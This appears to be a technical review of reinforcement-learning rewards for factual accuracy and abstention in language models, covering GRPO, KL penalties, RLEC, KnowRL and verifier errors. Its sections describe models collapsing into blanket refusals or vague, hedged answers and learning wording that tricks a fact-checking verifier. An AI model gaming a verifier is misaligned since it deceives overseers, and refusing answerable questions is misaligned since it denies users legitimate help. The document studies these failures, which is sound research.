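Multiplying the penalty by nine increases the gap between abstaining and being wrong by less than a factor of two, and shrinks the gap between being right and abstaining by four fifths. The ratio between the two gaps is still nine, so the answer threshold is still 90%. But much of the change comes from weakening the incentive to answer rather than strengthening the incentive to avoid errors.

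### How the penalty trades off against the KL penalty

Over many updates, the model moves towards a balance between the reward and the KL penalty. For a fixed reward r, there is a formula for the ideal result, which Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use as the starting point for a training method:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

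The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so multiplying all rewards and β by the same number doesn't change the ideal model. With the standard rewards, the odds of a wrong answer against an abstention shrink by a factor of exp(λ/β). For λ = 3, that factor is about 20 at β = 1 but only 1.35 at β = 10.

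The reference model might answer a question correctly 30% of the time, answer it wrongly 60% of the time, and abstain 10% of the time. With β = 1 and λ = 1, these three probabilities become proportional to 0.3 × e, 0.6/e and 0.1. The first two rows after the reference model in the table below show the ideal results.

| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30 | 60 | 10 |
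| Ideal model, λ = 1 | 72 | 19 | 9 |
| Ideal model, λ = 3 | 86 | 3 | 11 |
| Can choose only whether to answer, λ = 1 | 29 | 58 | 13 |
| Can choose only whether to answer, λ = 3 | 21 | 42 | 37 |

The ideal model's accuracy more than doubles, while it abstains only slightly more often. This is possible because the formula can raise the probability of the right year and lower the probability of every wrong one. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives the formula over all possible probability distributions, before introducing a model with parameters. A real network can learn the answers to its training questions, but on a new question it can't move probability to the right year unless something inside it distinguishes that year from the wrong ones.

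The last two rows show the opposite extreme, a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It can change only how often it answers, and one third of its answers are right however often it does. Under λ = 3, an answer then earns −5/3 on average, so the best balance is to abstain 37% of the time. Real models fall between the two extremes. The better a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, the more a penalty can improve its answers instead of just reducing their number.

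For a model of this limited kind, β also determines how sharply behaviour changes at the answer threshold. Training multiplies the odds of answering by

exp([p − λ(1 − p)]/β)

where p is the probability that an answer is correct. Take λ = 1, which puts the threshold at 50%, and a reference model that answers 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal result is still to answer more than half the time unless p is below about 39%. As β approaches zero, that figure approaches 50%.

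Developers now often use a very small β. Brantley and colleagues used 0.001 in the second stage of their training. So did *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), which found that larger values could stall training and smaller ones could make the model collapse. Many projects that train reasoning models with checkable answers turn the KL penalty off entirely, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A small β lets the model follow the reward more closely but offers less protection when the verifier is wrong.

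If the reference model gives an abstention a probability of zero, the formula gives it zero in the ideal model too, whatever the reward. An abstention with a probability of 0.03% in the reference model can become common in the ideal model when β is small, but only because the formula takes every possible response into account. Actual training has to sample an abstention before it can reward it.

### Where the reward is placed

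If a ten-sentence answer contains one false sentence and the penalty falls on the last token, it lowers the return for all ten sentences, and the value network has to learn which sentence caused the penalty. A developer can instead put the penalty at the end of the false sentence. PPO calculates the return at each token from the rewards still to come, so the penalty no longer lowers the return for the sentences after the false one.

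In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a model on questions with supporting passages. People marked sentences in a model's answers that were wrong or couldn't be verified from the passages, and a reward model learned to predict these marks. During PPO training, the last token of each sentence received +0.5 if the reward model predicted no mark and −0.5 if it predicted one. Separate rewards covered relevance and completeness, and a KL penalty applied to each token. The factual reward alone is equivalent to λ = 1 for each sentence.

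The factual reward model accepted 74.9% of sentences from the initial model, 78.1% after ordinary preference training and 81.6% after sentence-level training. Human raters also found fewer factual errors with the sentence-level version. But that version used three specialised reward models, while ordinary preference training used one general score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the reward is placed.

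Another experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of reward timing, though it concerns toxic language. The team trained GPT-2 with a single toxicity scorer, either giving one reward for the whole text or rewarding each sentence for how much it changed the toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so only the timing differed. Average peak toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with one reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text than the single reward did.

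Placing rewards precisely helps only if the verdicts behind them are right. The factual reward model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, so more than one in five could receive a reward with the wrong sign. Its mistakes were often on sentences that heavily rephrased the passages.

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) places the signal more precisely and allows for unreliable verdicts. A language model extracts claims from the reasoning and identifies the tokens that express each one. An entailment-based verifier gives every claim a score h between 0 and 1, which the system converts to r = 2h − 1. The system then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict probably rested on that evidence and receives a weight w close to 1. If the score hardly changes, the weight is lower.

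The system starts from the advantage A that GRPO assigns to the whole response. The tokens of each claim then receive

(1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|

Suppose a response reaches the right answer and has an advantage of +1, but contains a false claim with r = −0.9. If w is 0.7, the claim's tokens receive an advantage of −0.33, so training discourages the claim while reinforcing the rest of the response. If w is 0.2, they receive +0.62, and the doubtful verdict makes little difference. During training, this calculation reversed the direction of the update for 10.7% of claims.

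The gains were small, and most came from ordinary GRPO. Averaged over four hallucination tests, Qwen2.5-3B scored 17.9 before training, 23.2 after GRPO with rewards for format and correct answers, and 25.4 with FARCA. Giving every token in a sentence the same averaged signal lowered FARCA's score to 24.4, as did treating all verdicts as fully reliable, though these one-point differences could partly reflect chance. FARCA's reward also gives no credit for abstaining, so assigning the signal to tokens more precisely doesn't change the model's incentive to guess.

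### How GRPO sets expectations

GRPO replaces the value network with a direct comparison. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and the average reward in the group serves as the expected reward. The advantage of an answer is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in the answer this same advantage, so it can't single out the wrong year in the Bellevue example. The update then uses the same clipping as PPO. GRPO needs less memory because it has no value network. When Brantley and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, GRPO used 78% of the available memory at its peak and PPO used 93%, while training time was almost the same.

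With the standard rewards, an abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group mean is negative. If a group contains k right answers and m wrong ones, that happens when k is less than λm, which is the same as

k/(k + m) < λ/(1 + λ)

GRPO therefore compares the accuracy of the sampled answers with the answer threshold, and this comparison is noisy when a group has only a few answers. Suppose λ is 3, so the threshold is 75%, and the model is right 80% of the time when it answers. In a group with one abstention and seven answers, the abstention still has a positive advantage about 42% of the time.

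Wei and colleagues, who use this form of GRPO in TruthRL, found that during training abstention became more common in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. The binary reward scores wrong answers and abstentions the same, so a group containing only those gives neither an advantage.

### Why stated thresholds had no effect

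A fixed penalty trains the model for one answer threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to train a single model for all thresholds, using a method they called explicit risk thresholding. For each question they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty to t/(1 − t). They trained the model with GRPO and tested it on competition maths. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even at a threshold of 0. They suggested that varying the threshold made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

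He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the problem to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a group contains only two different rewards, and a fraction q of the answers receive the higher one, the advantages are

higher reward: +√((1 − q)/q)

lower reward: −√(q/(1 − q))

The sizes of the rewards have disappeared. Take a group of three abstentions and five wrong answers. The average reward is −0.625λ, so an abstention is 0.625λ above it and a wrong answer 0.375λ below it. The standard deviation is also proportional to λ, and dividing by it cancels λ completely. A group with all three outcomes behaves differently:

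| Group of eight | λ | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 abstain, 5 wrong | 1 | abstain +1.29, wrong −0.77 | abstain +0.63, wrong −0.38 |
| 3 abstain, 5 wrong | 9 | abstain +1.29, wrong −0.77 | abstain +5.63, wrong −3.38 |
| 2 right, 3 abstain, 3 wrong | 1 | right +1.44, abstain +0.16, wrong −1.12 | right +1.13, abstain +0.13, wrong −0.88 |
| 2 right, 3 abstain, 3 wrong | 9 | right +0.90, abstain +0.68, wrong −1.29 | right +4.13, abstain +3.13, wrong −5.88 |

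Only groups with all three outcomes still reflect the size of the penalty after the division. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. At first most groups had two outcomes, but eventually most had only one, and those groups produce no update. The model therefore received almost the same signal for a stated threshold of 10% as for one of 90%.

Whitening across a batch avoids this problem because it divides the rewards for every question by the same number. The cancellation also means that, in a group with two outcomes, a larger λ can't outweigh a given β as it does in the formula for the ideal model, because GRPO usually adds the KL penalty separately, after standardising the rewards.

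Despite the cancellation, λ still matters when the penalty is fixed. TruthRL's models abstained more when the reward for abstaining was higher, and Jha and colleagues' multiple-choice models were very sensitive to that reward. In those experiments, every three-outcome group pushed the model towards the same threshold, so a weak signal could build up. A model that has to follow the threshold in its prompt must learn a different behaviour for each threshold from the same small number of groups.

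### Restoring the size of the penalty

RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, subtracts the group mean but leaves out the division. This restores the differences in the last column of the table, but it also exposes the model to very large penalties, such as 99 at a stated threshold of 99%. Questions with high thresholds can dominate the updates and make training unstable.

Their solution is to multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b. Every outcome for a given question shrinks by the same factor, so the answer threshold stays at t. The setting b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, with these effects:

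| Stage of training | b | Right / wrong at t = 50% | Right / wrong at t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −9 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.32 / −2.85 |
| End | 1 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

The large penalties early on teach the model to distinguish the thresholds, and the smaller ones later keep training stable.

The team trained two Qwen3 base models on 30,000 maths and general-knowledge questions, with eight answers per question and no KL penalty. They tested the models on eight sets of maths, science and factual questions. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with explicit risk thresholding or TruthRL's fixed penalty hardly responded to the threshold. When it had to answer every question,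 RLEC's accuracy was 57.4%, close to the 58.2% of a model trained only for correct answers.

Putting the division back made the abstention rates for different thresholds almost identical again, which is good evidence that the division matters, though it may not be the whole explanation. When He and colleagues doubled the group size for explicit risk thresholding to 16, more groups on the maths questions kept all three outcomes, but the model still barely distinguished the thresholds. It also failed to distinguish them without the division when b stayed at 1. In that case, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is 1 at every threshold.

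The case for the gradual schedule is weaker than the case for removing the division. With b fixed at 0.5, the model took about 400 steps to separate the thresholds but ended up meeting them slightly better than the scheduled version did. The scheduled version was slightly more accurate when it had to answer. He and colleagues ran each version only once, so these small differences may not be reliable.

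Without the division, however, a model that rarely abstains may learn to do so more slowly when the penalty is small. If one answer in a group of eight is an abstention and the rest are wrong, the abstention's advantage is 2.65 with the division but only 0.88 without it at λ = 1.

RLEC also missed its target, with 81% accuracy at a stated threshold of 90%, and the shortfall was largest on questions that test factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the 4-billion-parameter RLEC model's accuracy on answered questions was an average of 38 percentage points below the stated threshold, compared with 39 for the model trained only for correct answers. The RLEC model gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained more often, but it was little better at identifying the questions it could answer.

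## When the model learns to abstain or say less

Training can increase abstention much more than it did with RLEC, until a model refuses almost everything or writes answers with almost no content. Such a model makes few false statements, so a factuality reward may score it above a more useful model.

### Why silence can earn the most

A response that makes no claims contains nothing for a verifier to reject. It earns 0 under the standard scoring and the maximum of 1 under Binary RAR.

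Suppose λ is 2 and a model gets 40% of its training questions right. Answering every question earns an average of 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.8, so abstaining on everything, which earns 0, is a large improvement. If the model is right 90% of the time on one third of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest, it could do better still by answering only that third, which earns about 0.23 averaged over all questions. But it must first learn which questions those are. Abstaining on everything is probably easier to learn, because it only requires making one short phrase more likely everywhere.

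Long answers can have the same problem. With a penalty of λ = 2 for each unsupported claim, a biography scores below an empty answer if fewer than two thirds of its claims are supported. The ratio F/(T + 1) doesn't favour complete silence, because an empty answer scores 0, but it can still favour cautious text.

### Why the model stays silent

If all eight responses in a GRPO group abstain, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. The table is for a question the model gets right 80% of the time when it tries, above the 67% threshold for λ = 2.

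| Abstention rate | Groups of eight with only abstentions | Groups with at least one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 98% |
| 90% | 43% | 49% |
| 98% | 85% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.6% |

In GRPO, a single correct answer among seven abstentions still gets a large advantage, 2.65 after the usual division by the group's standard deviation. But when the model abstains 99.9% of the time, fewer than one group in 150 contains such an answer. PPO has a similar problem because its value network learns to predict the reward for abstaining, so another abstention has an advantage near zero and produces almost no update.

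Only the KL penalty still acts when all the rewards are equal, and many developers set it close to zero or leave it out.

### Four ways to say less

Refusing is the most visible way to avoid unsupported claims. The examples below concern the opening of Bellevue Hospital.

| Form | Example | What appears to improve | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't know." | Accuracy on attempted questions | Abstention rate, number of right answers |
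| Short answer | "It opened in New York." | Factual precision | Detail level, length |
| Vague wording | "It opened a long time ago." | Factual precision | Missing facts, lower ratings for usefulness |
| Hedging | "It may have opened in 1736 or 1811." | Number of contradictions | Number of hedging phrases |

RLEF's smallest model shortened its summaries by half, and FAITH, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues retested, gave one-word answers. Vague wording is harder to detect than shortened output because the number of claims can stay the same while each claim becomes less informative. For example, the model that Chen and colleagues trained on VeriScore tended to replace details with broad, trivially true statements.

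### How KnowRL collapsed into refusals

KnowRL (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards both a model's final answer and the facts in its reasoning. A correct answer scores 2, a refusal scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1. These values are equivalent to λ = 2, so refusing has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below two thirds. Another term adds or subtracts 1 for format. A FActScore term applies to the reasoning behind wrong answers and can reduce their penalty.

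The published KnowRL recipe starts with a supervised warm-up. Amatya and colleagues trained the model with and without it, using either the paper's settings or those in the released code. The code's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was ten times the paper's.

| Supervised warm-up | Settings | Refusals, first fifth of training (%) | Middle fifth (%) | Last fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
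| Yes | Paper | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No | Paper | 7.2 | 33.7 | 96.8 |
| No | Paper, with a code error repaired | 7.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Yes | Released code | 0.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| No | Released code | 65.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

In four of the five runs, the model ended up refusing almost everything, and responses shrank from 344 tokens to 89. The code error had removed a marker from the text that the factuality term scored, so about two fifths of responses had no extracted facts. Fixing the error didn't prevent the collapse. The released code also trained a smaller set of added weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

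Even in the one stable run, the model would have earned a higher reward by refusing every question. Its average reward settled at about −0.64, while refusing everything would have scored at least 0, since a refusal earns 1 and loses at most 1 for format. One likely reason the model didn't learn to do this is that the warm-up had made refusals rare, so training had few chances to reinforce them. In an early test on 300 questions, the warm-up cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%.

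KnowRL's released model shows how refusals can inflate a score. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, Amatya and colleagues reproduced the published gain, with accuracy rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. But this measure excludes refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The original model answered 9 of 449 attempted questions correctly, while the KnowRL model answered 2 of 35, so one fewer correct answer would have halved its accuracy.

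Refusing most of these questions may have been a reasonable choice. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33 while right answers fell by only seven, a trade most users would welcome. But the results don't show that the model had become more accurate.

### Short answers under Binary RAR

Binary RAR depends on the KL penalty to keep the model answering. Chen and colleagues found that with β = 0.001, answers became so brief that their AlpacaEval win rate fell, while with β = 0.003 they stayed informative.

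The formula for the ideal model doesn't explain this difference, because both values of β are tiny compared with a reward of 1. The difference may come from groups where every response passes the verifier. The rewards in such a group are equal, so only the KL penalty changes the model, and tripling β triples the penalty's pull towards the reference model's usual answers.

The right strength also seems to depend on the model. In the main experiments, the team trained Qwen3-4B with β = 0.003 but Qwen3-8B with β = 0.001, and the 8B model kept nearly all of its AlpacaEval score. They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

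A KL penalty won't always prevent refusals, as the copying experiments by Pham and colleagues showed.

### Giving up to become calibrated

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence with each answer and reward it for being calibrated. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. This reward seems to avoid any incentive to abstain, since the model can answer and state low confidence.

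Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, examined what happens when this is the only reward. One version uses the Brier score. If c is the stated confidence, a right answer earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The best confidence to state is the true probability p, and doing so earns, on average,

−p(1 − p)

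An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore earns −0.16, while a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns the maximum of 0. Log loss, which uses ln(c) for right answers and ln(1 − c) for wrong ones, has the same flaw.

A natural fix is to add 1 point for a right answer. If the Brier score has weight k, an honest answer with probability p of being right then earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 1 this equals p², so the reward always rises with the chance of being right. With k = 2 it is negative whenever p is below 50%, so giving up again earns more than answering honestly. Adding 1 point for a right answer to log loss leaves the same problem when p is below about 65%.

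The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting documents, after the team randomly removed two documents per question.

| Reward | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log loss only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Right answers plus log loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
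| Right answers plus Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Right answers plus Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

Both pure calibration rewards also reduced accuracy to about zero on the other three question sets, including easy maths problems that the model could otherwise solve 95% of the time. By the end of training, a model that had stopped answering questions might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. If it does this every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy.

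With k = 2, the model lost 16% of its accuracy on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as expected if it gave up mainly where it was likely to fail. But the formula doesn't predict when a model will discover this strategy. The same reward eliminated correct answers on one set of maths problems and barely changed accuracy on another, even on problems that the model solved less than a third of the time.

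### Charging for unnecessary refusals

If the developer knows which training questions have answers, the reward can penalise refusals on those questions alone. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on examples of good answers and refusals, then trained it with GRPO on maths problems, about 30% of which lacked information needed to solve them.

On an unanswerable problem, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. It received 0 for anything else. On an answerable problem, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for a refusal. The team also tested penalties of 0.5 and 0 for refusing answerable problems.

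The charge changes how sure the model must be that a problem is unanswerable before refusing pays. Let u be the probability that it is unanswerable, p the chance of solving it if it is answerable, and s the chance of explaining correctly what is missing if it is not. With a charge of d, refusing is better when

u(0.3 + 0.7s) > (1 − u)(p + d)

The threshold column below uses p = 0.6 and s = 0.8. The other columns give results on about 2,900 test questions from several subjects.

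| Charge for refusing an answerable question | Refusing pays when u is above | Right answers, answerable (%) | Refusals, answerable (%) | Refusals, unanswerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 41% | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| 1 | 65% | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

Without a penalty for refusing, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered. A penalty of 0.5 cut these refusals to 22.8% and raised accuracy by 11 points, but the model also refused fewer unanswerable questions. Doubling the penalty to 1 barely changed accuracy further. Refusals on unanswerable questions rose slightly, the opposite of what the formula predicts, so that change may be chance variation between runs.

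The mix of training questions had a larger effect than the size of the penalty. When Liang and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from training, the model refused only 0.5% of answerable questions and only 4.4% of unanswerable ones. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 67.5%, ten points higher than with the mixed training, so learning to refuse lowered its accuracy there.

This reward teaches the model to recognise questions that have no answer, not gaps in its own knowledge. On an answerable problem, a wrong guess always gets a higher reward than a refusal. Training the model to abstain on obscure but answerable questions would require a reward that also penalises wrong answers. Some methods adjust the size of the penalty by changing the reward for abstaining as the model's abstention rate changes.

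### Penalising hedges and omissions

A model can avoid errors in a long description by leaving out facts, which is harder to detect than a refusal. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) studied image captions, where a judge can check every statement against the picture. When the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, training reduced false statements, but the captions became much shorter and missed more facts.

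The alternative reward compares the caption with another caption of the same image. The judge lists the differences and uses the image to decide which caption is wrong in each case. It can mark an omission as an error, so a caption can lose reward for leaving out an important object. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, which prevents an empty caption from earning the maximum.

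Weighting different errors still involves a trade-off. One version of the reward weighted serious errors, mainly false statements, more heavily than omissions, and omissions more heavily than faults of style. These results come from 160 test images and predate the hedging penalty described below.

| Weights for style faults, omissions and false statements | False statements per caption | Missing facts per caption |
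|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Moving from the first row to the last removed 0.86 false statements per caption and added 0.43 missing facts.

To discourage hedging, *ClaimDiff-RL* instructs the judge to count a vague or two-way claim as an error when the image is clear. It also multiplies the reward by

exp[−0.1 · max(0, n − m)]

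where n is the number of phrases such as "possibly", "seems" or "red or orange", and m is a free allowance of one phrase per 90 words. A 200-word caption can contain two such phrases without penalty. With three it keeps about 90% of its reward, and with seven about 61%. The method finds these phrases with a fixed list of patterns, so a model could still learn to hedge in ways the list doesn't cover.

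This penalty on hedges such as "probably" suits captions because the picture usually shows whether a claim is true. It would be less suitable for questions the model answers from memory. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about when Bellevue Hospital opened, "it probably opened in 1736" is more honest than a flat statement, but the penalty would discourage the model from including "probably".

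### Answering with a warning

*GRACE* gives the model an option besides answering confidently or refusing. The model reads a question and several retrieved passages. If it judges the evidence sufficient, it quotes the key sentences and answers. Otherwise, it gives its best answer from memory, with a warning that the passages don't support that answer.

A response in the correct format earns 0.5, and correctly choosing whether to include a warning earns another 1. When the evidence is sufficient, the model can earn more by quoting the right sentences and answering accurately. The reward ignores the accuracy of an answer given with a warning, so a lucky guess there earns nothing extra.

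About half of the training examples contain enough evidence to answer the question. In the other half, the team replaced the passages that held the answer with plausible distractors. They expected this balance to stop the model from always choosing the same option, but a model trained on unbalanced examples didn't do that either. Compared with the model trained on balanced examples, its overall accuracy was 0.8 points higher with the search tool used in the main tests and 3 points lower with an unfamiliar one.

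The table compares Qwen3-4B before and after this training with two other methods trained on the same model. Scores are for HotpotQA.

| | Right answers when evidence is sufficient (%) | Warnings or refusals when it isn't (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.5 | 60.8 | 77.8 |
| TrustAlign | 11.5 | 96.6 | 46.2 |
| ARENA | 90.5 | 38.7 | 69.4 |
| GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 | 81.2 |

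TrustAlign, which learns from preference pairs, refused nearly everything, while ARENA, a reinforcement learning method that does not reward recognising missing evidence, answered too often. *GRACE* improved modestly on the original model in both columns. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, it raised the rate of correct warnings from 42.2% to 74.9%, but the rate of correct answers fell from 78.8% to 74.3%.

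These scores count a warning as correct whether or not the accompanying answer is right, so they show that the model often recognised missing evidence but don't measure the quality of its best guesses. Adding warnings also doesn't solve the original problem of the model getting stuck. If all eight responses to an answerable question carry an unnecessary warning, each earns 0.5 and the model gets no signal to change. *GRACE* uses no KL penalty that could pull the model back towards its starting behaviour.

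### Telling selective abstention from blanket abstention

A useful model abstains mainly on questions it would have answered incorrectly. Accuracy on attempted questions alone can't show whether a model does this, because a model that answers one easy question correctly and refuses 999 others would score 100%.

Binary RAR's results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, allow a better test. Chen and colleagues first allowed Qwen3-8B to abstain, then asked it for its best guess on every question. The last column shows the results the original model would have had if it had abstained at random as often as the trained model did. The shares of right answers are calculated from the other published figures.

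| | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Random abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4 | 18.0 | 10.0 |
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | 34.8 |
| Abstained | 8.4 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3 | 40.2 | 22.3 |
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20.2 |

Accuracy on attempted questions nearly doubled, and the model kept most of its correct answers, far more than it would have kept by abstaining at random. Accuracy when the model was forced to answer hardly changed, so the model had not lost knowledge. Random abstention would also leave forced accuracy unchanged, so that result alone doesn't show that the model learned when to abstain.

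Comparing the two tests gives an estimate of false refusals, which are questions the model abstained on but could have answered correctly. The model answered 20.6% of all questions correctly when forced to answer and 18.0% when free to abstain. The difference is 2.6 points, so only about one abstention in twenty was a false refusal. This estimate assumes that the instruction to guess didn't change the model's other answers.

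Liang and colleagues define a false refusal differently, as any refusal of a question that has an answer. Their 20.4% therefore includes questions the model would have got wrong, where abstaining may have been sensible. To separate these from questions it would have got right, a tester would have to ask the model for its best answer to each refused question.

A model that learns to abstain selectively may still answer too often. At λ = 1, the trained model would score −8.8 points per 100 PopQA questions, compared with 0 for abstaining on all of them, because it was wrong more often than right when it answered.

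## When the model exploits the verifier's errors

Saying less is one way to raise a factuality reward without becoming more accurate. Another is to make claims that the verifier wrongly accepts.

When a verifier makes a false acceptance, it rewards an unsupported claim, so training can make such claims more common. A false rejection penalises a supported claim, which pushes the model to make fewer claims.

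### How the errors move the answer threshold

The threshold for an imperfect verifier depends on s, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and f, the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. With t = λ/(1 + λ), answering pays when the probability p of being correct satisfies

p > (t − f)/(s − f)

The table applies this formula to five imaginary verifiers. The thresholds are calculations from the standard scoring, not experimental results.

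| Verifier | s | f | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Some of both errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 81% | never pays |
| Many false rejections | 0.7 | 0.1 | 67% | never pays | never pays |
| Many false acceptances | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20% | 70% | never pays |
| Exploited | 0.9 | 0.8 | always pays | always pays | never pays |

In the second row, the two errors cancel at λ = 1, so the threshold stays at 50%. At λ = 9, even an answer that is certainly correct has an expected reward of zero, because a 10% chance of losing nine points offsets a 90% chance of gaining one.

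A penalty can separate good answers from bad ones only if t lies between f and s. If t is below f, an answer that is certainly wrong still earns more than abstaining. If t is s or higher, no answer earns more than abstaining.

The formula treats f as fixed, but f is an average over the answers that the model currently writes, and training changes those answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong dates for the opening of Bellevue Hospital, but 80% of them when the sentence begins "Hospital records confirm that". At λ = 3, a plainly stated wrong date receives an average reward of −2.6, and the same date with the extra words receives +0.2. Training will therefore favour the extra words. Raising λ to 9 would make the average reward for the wrong date negative again, but it would also remove the gain from correct ones. If the verifier always accepted the wording, no penalty would help,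 because it would never be applied.

### What fact-checking verifiers get wrong

Amatya and colleagues measured the errors of VeriScore, which checks each claim in an answer against web search results. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims, using the search results but without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 203. Of these, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected.

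These percentages give the chance that a given verdict is right, while s and f give the chance that a given kind of claim passes. Converting them to s and f requires the share of claims that VeriScore accepts. In biographies by the original Llama model, it accepted 12.0 of 27.6 claims on average. At that rate, out of every 100 claims, it would accept about 42 correctly and 1 wrongly, and reject about 37 correctly and 20 wrongly. That gives an s of about 0.68 and an f of about 0.03.

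With those values, adding a claim at λ = 1 raises the expected reward only if the evidence has at least a 72% chance of supporting it, and at λ = 3 adding a claim never raises it. On general fact-seeking instructions, where VeriScore accepted about two thirds of the claims, the same conversion gives values of 0.85 and 0.09, and the thresholds are 54% at λ = 1 and 87% at λ = 3. The conversion is rough because the audited claims came from six versions of the model and the calculation leaves out claims on which the two researchers disagreed. It still suggests that VeriScore's main fault is rejecting too many supported claims.

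The choice of evidence affects how often the verifier wrongly accepts claims relative to how often it wrongly rejects them. When it used passages from the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, it was right about 76% of the claims it accepted and 78% of those it rejected. Errors also arise before the verifier judges a claim. In one biography, VeriScore gave separate credit to two nearly identical claims that the subject was a community leader, so a model could gain reward by repeating itself.

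RLEF, the entailment reward for news summaries, missed details that were true but absent from the article, such as Kevin O'Malley's post as ambassador. Human raters also found five contradictions and five major fabrications among the summaries they rejected.

Roit and colleagues suspect that the verifier's memorised knowledge overrode the article. The summariser and the verifier were both built on Google's T5 language model, so they had probably memorised many of the same facts. If so, when the summariser added a detail from memory, the verifier was likely to approve it from memory too. A reader may not mind if the detail is true, but the verifier would approve an outdated fact in the same way. The gap between the verifier and the raters didn't widen during training, so RLEF seems to have left this weakness in place without teaching the summariser to exploit it much further.

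### Random errors and errors the model can trigger

How often a verifier makes an error is a poor guide to how much that error harms training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatically checked rewards, mostly for maths and code. It distinguishes random errors, which are unrelated to how the answer looks, from systematic errors, which depend on something in the answer, such as a keyword.

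Random errors multiply the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers by s − f. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1), the difference is 80% of its full size, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so this tolerance depends on the model.

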